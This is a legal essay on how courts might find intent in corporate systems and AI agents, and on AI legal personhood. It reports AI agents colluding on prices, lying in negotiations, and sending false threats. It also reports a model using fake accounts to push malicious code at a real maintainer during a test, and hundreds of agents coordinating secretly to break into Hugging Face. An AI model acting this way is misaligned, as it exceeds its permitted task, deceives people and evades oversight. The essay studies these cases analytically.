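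Her favourite example is a cake recipe. Someone who follows one means to bake a cake, and must know a little about flour and eggs. It doesn't matter if a food processor does the mixing, or even if a helper joins in wrongly believing that the recipe will fail. But if the cook says she is making cakes, keeps producing pancakes and starts selling them, she is really using a pancake recipe. Similarly, a company's official zero-tolerance policy on fraud means little if its training and bonuses encourage fraud.

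Bant derives several states of mind from a company's systems:

- The company deliberately does whatever its system does when it runs as designed.
- It intends a particular result if the system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does.
- It knows the facts that the system depends on.
- It is reckless if it unreasonably keeps running the system despite obvious risks or repeated harm.

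The rule about knowledge is probably the most persuasive. National Exchange, an Australian company, sent shareholders unsolicited offers to buy their shares for much less than they were worth. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values, but 257 people accepted anyway. The scheme could make money only if some recipients didn't understand it, so National Exchange must have known that some wouldn't, even if nobody there could have named one.

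The theory is less convincing when the fault is something a system lacks. From 2015 to 2019, companies in the AMP financial group charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice. AMP's software deducted the fees automatically, with no working check to stop it when a customer died. Bant rejects the excuse of a "systems error" because the software did what AMP had set it to do, and an insurer knows that people die. She thinks AMP may have been reckless or even dishonest.

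Her case is strong for the period after AMP learned of the problem and kept charging. Before that, the missing check could easily have been carelessness. Bant (2025), *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, requires the user of a system to prove that a result was a mistake. That is reasonable in a claim for repayment but harder to accept in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove intent.

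### What the High Court of Australia decided

The High Court of Australia gave systems intentionality its most important support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, whose students paid for vocational courses with government loans. Some people enrolled without realising it, or were unsuited to the course, and ended up with debts but no benefit. The college used to phone new students to check on them and, before their fees became due, withdraw those who showed no sign of studying. It dropped both safeguards to increase its profits. Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct* puts the amount the college claimed for unwitting or unsuitable students at about A$54 million.

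Australian consumer law forbids unconscionable business conduct, including an unconscionable "system of conduct", and the regulator does not have to identify a particular victim. All seven judges ruled against the college. In the extracts printed by the legal journal Hearsay, Justice Gordon adopted Bant's reasoning and wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". She inferred that the college intended the result because it had dismantled controls that it knew protected students. She listed evidence a court might use, including staff testimony, sales scripts, promotion criteria, audit results and the default settings of automated programs.

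Justice Edelman similarly held that a company can act and intend through a system, including an automated one, but he required that someone had built the system with the authority of the company's senior people. He compared this to Australian football, in which the Fremantle Dockers can score a point when an opponent forces the ball through the posts, though no Docker kicked it.

Edelman also defined intention quite narrowly. An actor intends a result only if it is their goal or a means they chose to reach it. Foreseeing the result, even as inevitable, is only evidence of that choice. The actor need not like the result, though. For example, a man who flies to Manchester to escape his pursuers intends to go there, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

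Bant objects to requiring senior authority because directors could shield the company from liability by staying ignorant of a bad practice that middle managers teach to every new recruit and reward with bonuses. She would treat the company as having adopted that practice, whatever the directors knew. This seems right for large companies, since otherwise they could escape liability in much the same way as under *Tesco*.

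The authority of the systems reasoning is unclear. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning, while Bant says only that this is arguable. Even if Cheong is right, the four judges did not all endorse the same version. The statute also refers expressly to systems and does not make intent a separate requirement, whereas most serious crimes do. Cheong argues that English courts are moving in the same direction in cases about parent companies' responsibility for their subsidiaries. But those cases concern negligence, so they are weak evidence that English judges would find intent in a system.

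The court also held that Mr Wills, an executive of the parent company and the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, knew the essential facts and took part in the contravention. So the judges never had to decide whether a company can intend something when nobody in it does. Bant thinks the reasoning could extend much further, and suggests in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* that it might apply to Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts.

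### Algorithms as part of a company's mind

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, warned in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that if corporate misconduct always means employee misconduct, companies will become increasingly immune from liability as algorithms replace employees.

Diamantis's solution, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, draws on the extended mind thesis from philosophy, which holds that a mind includes anything outside the brain that helps enough with thinking, such as a calculator. A bank's lending algorithm can then be part of the bank's mind, just as a forgetful man's address book can be part of his memory. Bant also counts algorithms as part of how a company thinks, but she looks at what the whole system is for. Diamantis would let a court infer a company's state of mind from its behaviour, much as it does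 with a person.

The address book comparison works well for a customer database, because the company put the information there. It works less well for a program that devises a plan nobody at the company has thought of. Such a program is more like an accountant, whose ideas are not normally considered part of a client's mind, even if the client profits from them.

A later proposal, in *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), avoids this problem by treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm caused as if a human employee had caused it. This is simpler to use because courts already have rules about employees. But for a crime of intent, those rules require an employee who had the relevant intent, so a court would still have to decide what the algorithm intended.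 Diamantis had already acknowledged in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) the more basic difficulty that the law has no settled account of what it means for an algorithm to act.

### A price agreement that no employee knew about

Suppose a company runs 30 car parks and has an AI agent set its prices, with instructions to increase profits. The agent discovers that it can send messages to the AI agent of the only local rival. It proposes that neither company charge less than £12 a day, and the other agent accepts. Both agents keep to this minimum for five months. The messages are in a log that no employee reads. Prosecutors charge the company with an offence that requires an intention to fix prices.

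The messages matter because competition law usually requires an agreement or understanding. If the agents had only watched and matched each other's prices, the company might have committed no offence. Gilbert + Tobin's *Succumbing to a threat is not enough* discusses a 2025 boycott case in which Australia's High Court took a fairly strict view of this requirement. As the title indicates, giving in to a threat does not by itself create an understanding. Here the agents exchanged an offer and an acceptance, so the remaining problem is intent.

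| Way of finding intent | Did the company intend to fix prices? |
|---|---|
| Any employee (*New York Central*) | No, because no employee intended it |
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | No, because the board knew nothing |
| Purpose of the rule (*Meridian*) | Probably not, because whoever the court chose would have known nothing |
| Collective knowledge | No, because no employee knew of the messages |
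| Corporate culture | Perhaps, if managers tolerated this sort of thing, for instance by telling staff never to ask how the agent made its money |
| Senior manager (UK, 2023) | No, because no manager committed an offence |
| Systems intentionality | Perhaps, depending on what the system usually does and how the company responded |
| Extended corporate mind | Probably, if the agent is part of the company's mind and its messages show a plan |
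| Employed algorithm | Yes, if a court accepts that the agent intended it |

On Bant's view, the company clearly intended to let the agent set prices. Investigators could test whether the company also intended to fix them by running the agent 100 times with the same instructions and access to the rival. If the agent proposed a deal in 80 runs, the system would be apt to produce collusion, whereas a deal in only two runs would look more like an accident.

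Even 80 runs out of 100 wouldn't show that the company knew about the collusion. National Exchange's scheme needed confused shareholders, but the car park company's system didn't need a price agreement, because the agent might have raised profits by offering discounts on quiet days. The company would be in a much worse position, like the cook who keeps selling pancakes, if it had carried on after a driver complained in the third month that both firms always raised their prices on the same morning and a manager replied that the computer decides.

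Edelman's approach might lead to a finding of intent sooner. He would apply the concept of intention to the system as if it were a natural person. A person who agreed a minimum price to increase profits would have chosen price-fixing as a means. The company would reply that its directors had authorised an agent to set prices, not to make deals with competitors. A court would then have to decide whether the deal resulted from the system the directors had approved.

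### When there are no people behind the system

Most of the older rules are poor precedents for machine intent because they depend on a human mind. The managers in *New York Central* meant to pay the refunds, so the case shows that a court can treat one person's intent as a company's, but not that intent can exist where nobody had any. Gervais and Nay's comparison with companies therefore supports their views on attribution much better than it supports the idea that intent needs no mind.

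Punishment also depends on people. When a court fines a company, its shareholders lose money and may replace the directors, so the directors have some reason to obey the law. Mukherjee and Chang note that lawyers still debate whether fines adequately punish or deter companies, which cannot go to prison. An AI agent has no shareholders, but this hardly matters while an ordinary company uses it. The car park company would pay the fine, and its owners would probably want someone to check the log from then on.

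The comparison fails when a company has no people left. Gervais and Nay write that several American states already allow an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Suppose the car park company were one of these, and its founder had died, leaving no heirs or staff. *New York Central*, *Tesco*, *Meridian* and the senior-manager rule would all require a guilty person, and there would be none. A fine could help to repay overcharged drivers, but no shareholder would feel the loss, and the agent would change its behaviour only if it was trying to avoid fines. Bant prefers findings of intent to strict liability partly because they express stronger condemnation, but condemnation would also have little effect on a company with nobody in it.

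Systems intentionality would still be somewhat useful. A court could examine the agent's instructions, its permission to contact competitors and what it did after the driver complained. This might distinguish a business that depends on collusion, which the court could close, from one with a fault that an engineer could fix, which it could order repaired. The court could do either without having to find a person to blame.

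If an AI system ran a whole company and rewrote its procedures every night, it would be hard to say which practices the company had adopted. In an ordinary company, managers adopt a practice by teaching it, rewarding it or failing to stop it. In the AI-run company, there might be no difference between the company adopting a practice and the practice simply occurring.

Bant also assumes that code "has no autonomy in decision-making", so a court can identify the company's choices from the program's settings. That is true of AMP's fee software, which kept deducting money because somebody had set it to. It is much less true of the systems Mukherjee and Chang describe, which devise their own strategies and create other agents to carry them out. Such systems are opaque, so a judge could not infer a purpose from their settings as she could from a schedule of fees. She would have to find out how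 the agent behaves when its circumstances change, for example whether it still tries to fix prices after someone blocks its messages to a rival.

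## The view that intent is a pattern of behaviour that can be tested in a machine

Some lawyers and computer scientists think that experiments can settle what a machine intends. They look for functional intent, a pattern of goal-directed behaviour. For example, an experimenter might block a pricing agent's messages to see whether it still tries to fix prices.

Testing a machine for intent is most useful when conduct is wrong only because of its purpose. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point out that competition law often forbids behaviour meant to drive other companies out of business. Cutting prices is normally legal, so if a court refuses to look for a purpose in a pricing algorithm, it can't enforce the rule against the company using that algorithm.

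### Intent for some purposes and not for others

Gervais and Nay make the fullest legal case for this view. They regard intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, so they want courts to consider whether treating a machine's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the legal rule being applied. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a prosecution, and they see this flexibility as an advantage.

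Suppose a debt-collection firm tells an AI agent to recover as much money as possible, and the agent sends debtors false threats of arrest. No programmer wrote the threats and no manager read them, so everyone at the firm can blame the agent. Gervais and Nay would treat the threats as intentional and hold the firm responsible, as a court would if an employee had sent them. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a US appeals court treated an algorithm's choice of videos as the platform's own expression.

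They would not convict the agent, because nobody can punish or shame it. Prosecutors should instead ask whether the people who deployed it knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

Courts would weigh five factors:

- autonomy and initiative, meaning that the system starts things and chooses its own methods
- goal persistence, meaning that it adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same objective
- inducement of reliance, meaning that its design predictably wins users' trust or affection
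- opacity, meaning that even its designers cannot properly explain what it did
- deployment context, such as health care, finance or use by children

Of the factors, only autonomy and persistence have much to do with intent. A scanner that looks for tumours in children could be opaque, trusted and used in a sensitive setting without pursuing any goal. Those are good reasons to hold its supplier liable for a missed tumour, but strange reasons to call the mistake intentional. Gervais and Nay accept that the factors do not prove intent in any deeper sense. A court could therefore hold the supplier liable without mentioning intent.

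Gervais and Nay also compare AI systems to animals. Dogs pursue goals, and the law holds their keepers liable for bites without deciding what the dog intended. Gervais and Nay think this supports their view because liability stays with people, and they add that AI systems have designers whose choices a court can examine. The comparison seems to support Ayres and Balkin at least as well, because a court can compensate the victim without deciding whether dogs have intentions. But it doesn't help with fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. If an AI agent lies to customers and no employee knew, a court has to find that intent in someone or something before it can call the lie fraud.

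### Fifty servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In one, an agent had to build a small web server that checks who its users are. They made this harder with missing software, files the agent had no permission to use, a network port that was already taken, and settings that became corrupted halfway through. They ran 50 trials and chose the order and severity of the failures at random.

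The agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely repeated a command that had failed and usually tried another method, sometimes rewriting the program in a different language. When it gave up, it explained what had stopped it. In several unsuccessful trials, it had written complete code but couldn't run it because of the obstacles. Gervais and Nay compare this to an attempted crime, since a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket still meant to steal.

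In a human defendant, this sort of persistence would be good evidence of purpose. But nothing in the experiment gave the agent a reason to change its goal. An ordinary installation script that stopped at the first error would also have scored zero for changing its goal, and Gervais and Nay describe no comparison group to help interpret that score. With 95% confidence, no changes in 50 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The agent's search for new methods is stronger evidence of purpose, because a script would not do that.

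The agent finished the job most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay suggest that the combination forced it to start again with a new design instead of patching the old one. They may be right, but 50 trials spread over several levels of severity are too few to rule out chance.

There are other reasons for caution. Gervais and Nay do not name the model they tested. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary scoring with little human help. Nay runs an AI-law company, so he has a commercial interest in how the law treats AI agents.

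A better experiment would give the agent a choice between goals. Halfway through, it could learn that the customer no longer wanted the server, or find an easy way to pass the final check without building a working server. An agent that took the shortcut would have been trying to pass the check all along, though its earlier persistence would look exactly like that of an agent trying to build a working server.

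In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer was told to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The seller was told to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and make sure the buyer complied. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. They invented terms that were not in their instructions and made temporary concessions to get a broader deal. They also lied, for example by claiming budget limits that did not exist.

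All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, usually in less than half the permitted rounds. Gervais and Nay take this as evidence of structured, strategic behaviour. It could also mean that both agents were mainly trying to reach a deal rather than get the best terms for their side. The lies are also ambiguous. An agent might invent a budget limit to pay less, or because people in its training text often mention one when they haggle. A court would want to know which explanation is right, and it couldn't determine that from persistence alone.

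### Definitions that an engineer could check

Hal Ashton, a computer scientist, has tried to turn the criminal law's main kinds of intent into definitions for algorithms. An agent D directly intends a result x by taking an action a if:

- D could have done something else
- D is able to observe or infer x
- D estimates that a could cause x
- D aims at x

The hard part is finding out what a machine aims at. Ashton suggests imagining a world in which action a cannot bring about result x. If the machine, D, would then choose a different action, a′, it was aiming at x. An intended result does not have to be likely. A sniper who fires from a great distance and expects to miss still intends to kill.

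An agent also intends the means to its ends. D intends x as a means if it directly intends another result y, one of the actions it takes to get y causes x, and y cannot happen without x. So a trader who must deceive the market to make a profit intends the deception. Ashton considers intending a means as blameworthy as direct intent.

A different rule covers side effects. D obliquely intends x if it intends y by doing a and is almost certain that x will follow, either from a or from achieving y. The rule does not apply if y is to avoid x. A robot surgeon that performs a desperate operation does not intend the patient's death, however likely it is, because the aim was to prevent it. The rule is close to the one in *Woollin*, but it explicitly covers plans that will probably fail. Someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to claim the insurance obliquely intends the passengers' deaths,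 because those deaths are almost certain if the bomb works.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Ashton's requirements but imagine that the result is guaranteed instead of impossible. An agent intended to cause an outcome o with action a if some other action a′ would have been just as good for it, had a′ been certain to cause o too. Leaving out some technical detail, the condition is:

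E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′) with o guaranteed]

U is how much the agent values what happens, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The idea is that if Alice's plants were sure to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, so she waters them to make them grow.

In their example of a side effect, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth £5,000 to Bob and the insurance pays £20,000.

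| What is guaranteed | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £20,000 | £5,000 | |
| The insurance money | £20,000 | £25,000 | Yes |
| The loss of Alice's car | £20,000 | £5,000 | No |

Bob lit the fire to get the money, because if the money were coming anyway, he would do better to keep his garage. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was not his aim. But guaranteeing both the money and the loss of the car would also make it better for him to leave the garage alone. Ward and colleagues therefore add that a set of outcomes counts as intended only if no smaller set would be enough to change his choice. The money is enough by itself, so the loss of the car does not count as intended.

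This definition is narrower than the law's, because an English jury could find oblique intent from Bob's knowledge that the fire would destroy the car. But the definition does depend on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues describe Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over.

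### Testing a machine without knowing what it wants

A language model's beliefs and values are harder to identify than Bob's, so Ward and colleagues offer a second version that depends only on behaviour. The tester guarantees the outcome, o, and watches whether the agent acts differently. The agent intended o only if π(M), what it does in the ordinary world, differs from π(M with o guaranteed), what it does in the altered one. As before, the tester should look for the smallest set of outcomes that makes a difference. The two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however the world changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

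They apply this to a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained program, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there for the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went after the coin wherever it was. Both programs would have seemed to be pursuing the coin if it had stayed at the end of the level.

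Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, after telling it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept trying when the user mentioned an apple. In a version where the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey". By this test, it intended the user to say both words, with "monkey" as a means to "banana".

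The test can give badly wrong results. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence triggered the refusal by signalling what the text was about. Changing the wording of a prompt rarely changes just one fact, so a tester needs to change the actual circumstances, or at least try many wordings.

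With that precaution, the test could help to tell spoofers from honest traders, who also cancel most of their orders. A regulator could run the trading program in a simulated market where the price is certain to rise whatever the program does. A program whose orders were meant to buy would have good reason to keep them in place. If it stopped placing them, it had probably been using them to push the price up.

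### Scores and logs

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose something more like an examination. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system from 0 to 4 points on each of five qualities:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or acting without being prompted
- temporal commitment, or sticking to a plan over time and through interruptions
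- coherence, or choosing steps that fit the goal and one another

The final score is the plain average. A score below 1.0 is level 0. Level 1 starts at 1.0, level 2 at 2.0, level 3 at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an AI system that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises them without being asked and suggests negotiating positions. They score it at about 3.0, which is level 3. The lawyer might then have to approve important clauses, and the system might have less freedom to make changes by itself.

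The average can hide a low score for foresight. A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 1, averages 3.4. So does one that scores 4 on foresight and coherence and 3 on the rest. Both are at level 3, but only the second is good at predicting the harm it will cause, and this difference could decide a case under the rules on oblique intent. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards.

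They have not validated the test. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far human scorers would agree, that the cut-offs are provisional, and that a system might change its behaviour for the examiner. Even a validated score would be of limited use in court, because it describes how a system generally behaves. John may be an excellent planner who always finishes what he starts, but a jury still has to decide whether he put the planks on the trail to hurt cyclists. The test is better suited to deciding, before anything has gone wrong, how closely people should supervise a system.

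Mukherjee and Chang propose a scheme, Operational Agency, for examining the evidence after harm has happened. A court would treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent and its ability to predict outcomes as a stand-in for foresight, and would judge from its safety design how much care somebody took. The court would then map how the people, companies and AI systems involved affected one another, and divide the blame among the people.

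If engineers trained a system with a reward for getting around copyright protection, Mukherjee and Chang would treat that reward as direct evidence that the engineers intended infringement. An instruction to maximise users' engagement "at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence. If the system had logged a warning that a conversation was likely to distress a user, the developer could hardly call the distress unforeseeable.

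This is probably the easiest of these proposals for a court to adopt, since judges already use companies' internal documents in much the same way. The proposal works best when someone chose the harmful goal. Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they suggest that a developer should be held responsible for risks mentioned in the training data, though they leave the details to the courts. A leading model's training text contains warnings about almost everything, so developers would be presumed to have foreseen nearly every accident.

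### Two attacks in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it used fake accounts to try to get malicious code past a software maintainer, though according to AISI (2026) no real-world harm resulted.

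Getting the code accepted looks like an intended means. The model's task was to get the flag, the code was a way to reach it, and the fake accounts were a way to get the code accepted. Ward and colleagues' method could be used to check this by testing whether the model still creates fake accounts when the maintainer approves the code at once. If it doesn't, it created them to get the approval.

It is harder to say whether the model intended to deceive or endanger a real person. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the model still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. If it believed that, it was mistaken, much as Louis was, about whom it was about to hurt.

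Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give reasons to doubt the excuse. In simulated repeats of the exercise, the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

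If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have led to fewer attacks. Still, its behaviour looks more like indifference than wanting to hurt anyone, because the attack served the task equally well whether or not the maintainer was real. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that is closer to knowledge or recklessness, depending on how certain the harm seemed, than to purpose.

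Even that conclusion is uncertain, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this one may not have believed what the testers told it. Its answer to a direct question is also weak evidence of what it took into account while attacking, just as a driver who admits that speeding is dangerous may not have considered the danger while speeding.

The other attack was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

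Investigators could test this explanation by repeating the exercise in a sealed simulation, giving some agents the scoring rules at the start and others the answers. If METR is right, the agents with the scoring rules should mostly not try to break in. Whether the agents wanted the rules or the answers would make little difference to whether they intended to break in, because breaking in was a means of getting either. A student who breaks into the school office to read the marking scheme intends to break in just as much as one who wants the exam paper.

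Ward and colleagues' definition is also hard to defend when many agents act together. It implies that an agent does not intentionally cause something that it thinks will happen whatever it does. If the last of 700 agents to join thought the other 699 were certain to get into Hugging Face anyway, it did not intend the break-in, and if every agent thought the same, none of them did. By the same logic, a soldier in a firing squad does not intend the prisoner's death if he thinks the others will kill the prisoner anyway. Criminal law avoids this result by holding people responsible for what they agree to do together. A definition for AI agents that work in teams would need a similar rule, but Ward and colleagues deal only with one agent making a single decision.

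### Borrowed goals, thermostats and derived intent

One objection is that these goals came from a prompt. GPT-4 had the goal of hearing the word "banana" only because somebody had given it that goal, and a new instruction would have ended it at once. But a hired killer also gets his goal from someone else, and he plainly intends his victim's death, even if he would have stopped had the client called off the killing.

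A prompt also often specifies only the goal. AISI told Mythos 5 to find a flag, and the model came up with the fake accounts itself. Gervais and Nay think the case for treating conduct as legally significant grows stronger as this gap between instruction and method widens. The objection is much more convincing when the instruction itself was criminal. If a user tells an agent to defraud his customers, a prosecutor can rely on the user's intent and does not need the agent's.

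Thermostats are a more serious problem. A thermostat keeps the heating on when someone opens a window, which looks like persistence. It also turns the heating off when sunshine warms the room, and Ward and colleagues detect intent by this kind of change. They acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers "a very broad range of systems", but reply that it fits a system better the more the system responds to changed circumstances as a rational agent would. A thermostat does not switch to another heater when the boiler breaks, whereas the agent in Gervais and Nay's experiment switched programming languages when its tools failed.

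Requiring the system to plan ahead would exclude the thermostat, but Ashton and Franklin argue that it would exclude too much. They discuss programs that learn by trial and error and then respond to each situation by looking up what has worked before. People do something similar when they drive home without thinking about the route, and they still intend to get home. The philosopher Antony Duff, whom they cite, doesn't mention a plan in his definition of acting with intent, which is wanting a result, believing that the act might bring it about, and acting because of that belief.

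However, it does mention a belief, and it is not obvious that a table of past successes contains one. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that such programs may resemble sleepwalkers, whom courts sometimes acquit because they were unaware of what they were doing. By contrast, a driver on a familiar route can say where she is going if someone asks.

So intent of this kind seems to be a matter of degree. An engineer deciding how much freedom to give an agent can work with degrees, and so can a judge weighing one piece of evidence among many. Degrees are awkward for a rule under which a company either committed fraud or didn't, because somebody would have to choose a cutoff between the thermostat and the negotiator, and the definitions don't provide one.

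The last objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer's states have at most derived intentionality. They are about something only because people have given them meaning, much as ink on a page means something only to people who can read. On this view, a program's apparent purpose is its designer's. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required intent to be original rather than derived, since the intent it recognises in companies and automated contracts is also derived.

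That reply is weaker than it looks, because courts have mostly derived a company's intent from a person who had it, and in the hardest AI cases no person had it. A better reply is that Searle's view doesn't easily explain the fake accounts. No one at Anthropic or AISI planned them, so the model can't have inherited that particular purpose from its designers. Searle could answer that the model learned the trick from the many stories of deception in its training text, but a burglar who learns a method from stories still intends the burglary.

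If the debt-collection agent's threats lead only to a claim for money, a court may never need to decide whether the agent's purpose was original or derived, because the firm pays either way. The question would matter much more if someone proposed to blame the agent itself. Gervais and Nay reject that idea and say an agent can show enough purpose for a court to hold its owner responsible without being "a candidate for blame".

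## The view that an AI with the right capacities should hold rights and duties

Gervais and Nay want AI agents' conduct to count in court without giving the agents any rights or duties. Other writers think a capable enough AI system should have both. It could then own money, make contracts in its own name and pay for the harm it causes.

### A program that manages a trust

In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could be a trustee, someone who holds property and manages it for another person's benefit. He imagined three stages. In the first, a program picks investments and sends out payments while a human trustee checks its work. In the second, the program invests so much better than people that those who set up trusts tell the trustee to follow its advice. In the third, someone setting up a trust names the program as trustee to save the human trustee's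 fee.

Companies can already be trustees, so a trustee doesn't have to be human. Solum thought the legal test should be whether the program could do the job, and that its inner life was irrelevant. He worried that it might not cope with events nobody had planned for. If the trust told it to buy Russian imperial bonds, it might keep buying them after the revolution because they had become cheap. That was a reasonable worry in 1992, but a current language model would probably take the revolution into account. He also worried that a program can't compensate people for its mistakes or go to prison, and better software doesn't solve that problem.

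In Solum's other example, an AI asks a court to free it from its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. He thought the AI's inner life would matter in this case, because it would be claiming protection for its own sake. If scientists had a well-supported theory of consciousness and the AI only imitated its symptoms, a judge would have a good reason to refuse. He found the argument that people own whatever they make less convincing, since parents don't own their children.

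The capacities an AI needs therefore depend on the right in question and the reason for it. An AI might qualify for free speech without feeling anything if the right exists to give the public useful information, but if it exists to protect the speaker's autonomy, someone would first have to show that the AI has autonomy.

Chopra and White (2011), in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argue more generally for the legal personhood of artificial agents. They do not think commerce requires it, having concluded in earlier work that the law can explain contracts made by software without treating the software as a person. Chopra (2013), in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, describes personhood as a matter of interpretation that depends on how we relate to and interact with the entity. People who had dealt with an AI trustee for 20 years might find it natural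 to sue the trustee itself. This plausibly explains how AI systems might come to be legal persons, but it is a weaker argument that they should be, because people also grow attached to chatbots that could not manage a trust.

### A test built from court decisions

A series of posts on the internet forum LessWrong, which includes *Three Prong Bundle Theory* (2025), tries to turn the idea into a procedure that courts could follow. It starts from the common theory that legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties, and that different legal persons can have different bundles. A company can own land, for example, but it can't marry. For each right an AI claims, it would have to prove that it can:

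- understand the right
- exercise the right by its own choice
- understand the duties that come with the right
- keep those duties

The first two requirements come from *Cruzan* (1990), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a woman in a vegetative state whose parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. The Court assumed that a competent person may refuse such treatment, but said that an incompetent person cannot make "an informed and voluntary choice" to refuse it. The requirement to understand duties draws on *Dusky*, the case on fitness for trial. A defendant may need his lawyer's help to understand the proceedings, so the series counts an AI as able to understand something if some possible and legal sequence of actions would lead it to understand.

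Suppose an AI claims the right to free speech. That right carries a duty not to libel people, so the AI must show that it can understand what libel is and avoid it. *Three Prong Bundle Theory* also requires that a court or the police be able to impose the proper consequences if the AI breaks its duty. An AI that runs on one server and cannot copy itself is easy to shut down, so it might qualify for a fairly broad set of rights. If an upgrade let it spread across a network, it might lose some of them. It could perhaps regain them by returning to a single machine and proving that it had never copied itself, though it is hard to see how anyone could prove that.

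The enforcement requirement has a good commercial argument behind it, since people are more willing to deal with someone they can sue. A reader of the series suggested that AI systems might deliberately make themselves punishable so that others would trust them. But the law does not require that a human be within reach of enforcement to count as a legal person. A man who flees to a country that won't send him back is still a legal person and owns his house.

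The precedents also give the test less support than it needs. Nancy Cruzan and the defendant in *Dusky* were both legal persons throughout. In Cruzan's case, the Court was deciding what evidence of her wishes Missouri could demand before her parents stopped the feeding. Both cases are about when a person can exercise a right or stand trial, not about who counts as a person.

The series' definition of "can" is also too broad. Retraining an AI is usually possible and legal, so an AI that understood nothing about libel could pass because an engineer might later retrain it to understand libel.

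### What courts have looked for

Nadia Banteka, another American law professor, studied 53 cases in which American courts had considered what makes an artificial entity, such as a company, a legal person. The courts relied on 32 different conditions. Some of them are much more common than others:

| Condition | Share of the 53 cases |
|---|---|
| A statute makes the entity a legal person | 47% |
| The entity can sue and be sued | 40% |
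| A statute implies that it is a legal person | 15% |
| It is similar enough to a human being | 6% |
| It has autonomy | 2% |

The last figure represents a single case. Intelligence and awareness, which scholars writing about AI discuss at length, were almost absent.

Banteka notes that some of this reasoning is circular. An entity can normally sue because it is a legal person, so its ability to sue is poor evidence that it should be one. She explains that this happened because companies were already trading and owning things before the law had a clear theory of what they were, and judges approved the existing practice. Similarly, if AI agents hold accounts and sign contracts for ten years under some temporary arrangement, a court might cite this as a reason to recognise them as legal persons.

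Banteka concludes that the cases don't support personhood for AI and that legislators should be cautious. Several courts stressed that the entity was made up of individual people, which an AI system isn't. The courts rarely mentioned autonomy or intelligence, but that is weak evidence of how judges would treat a machine. They had no reason to mention either, because nobody doubted that the people running a railway company could think. The finding about statutes is more useful, because it suggests that legislatures will usually decide whether to grant personhood.

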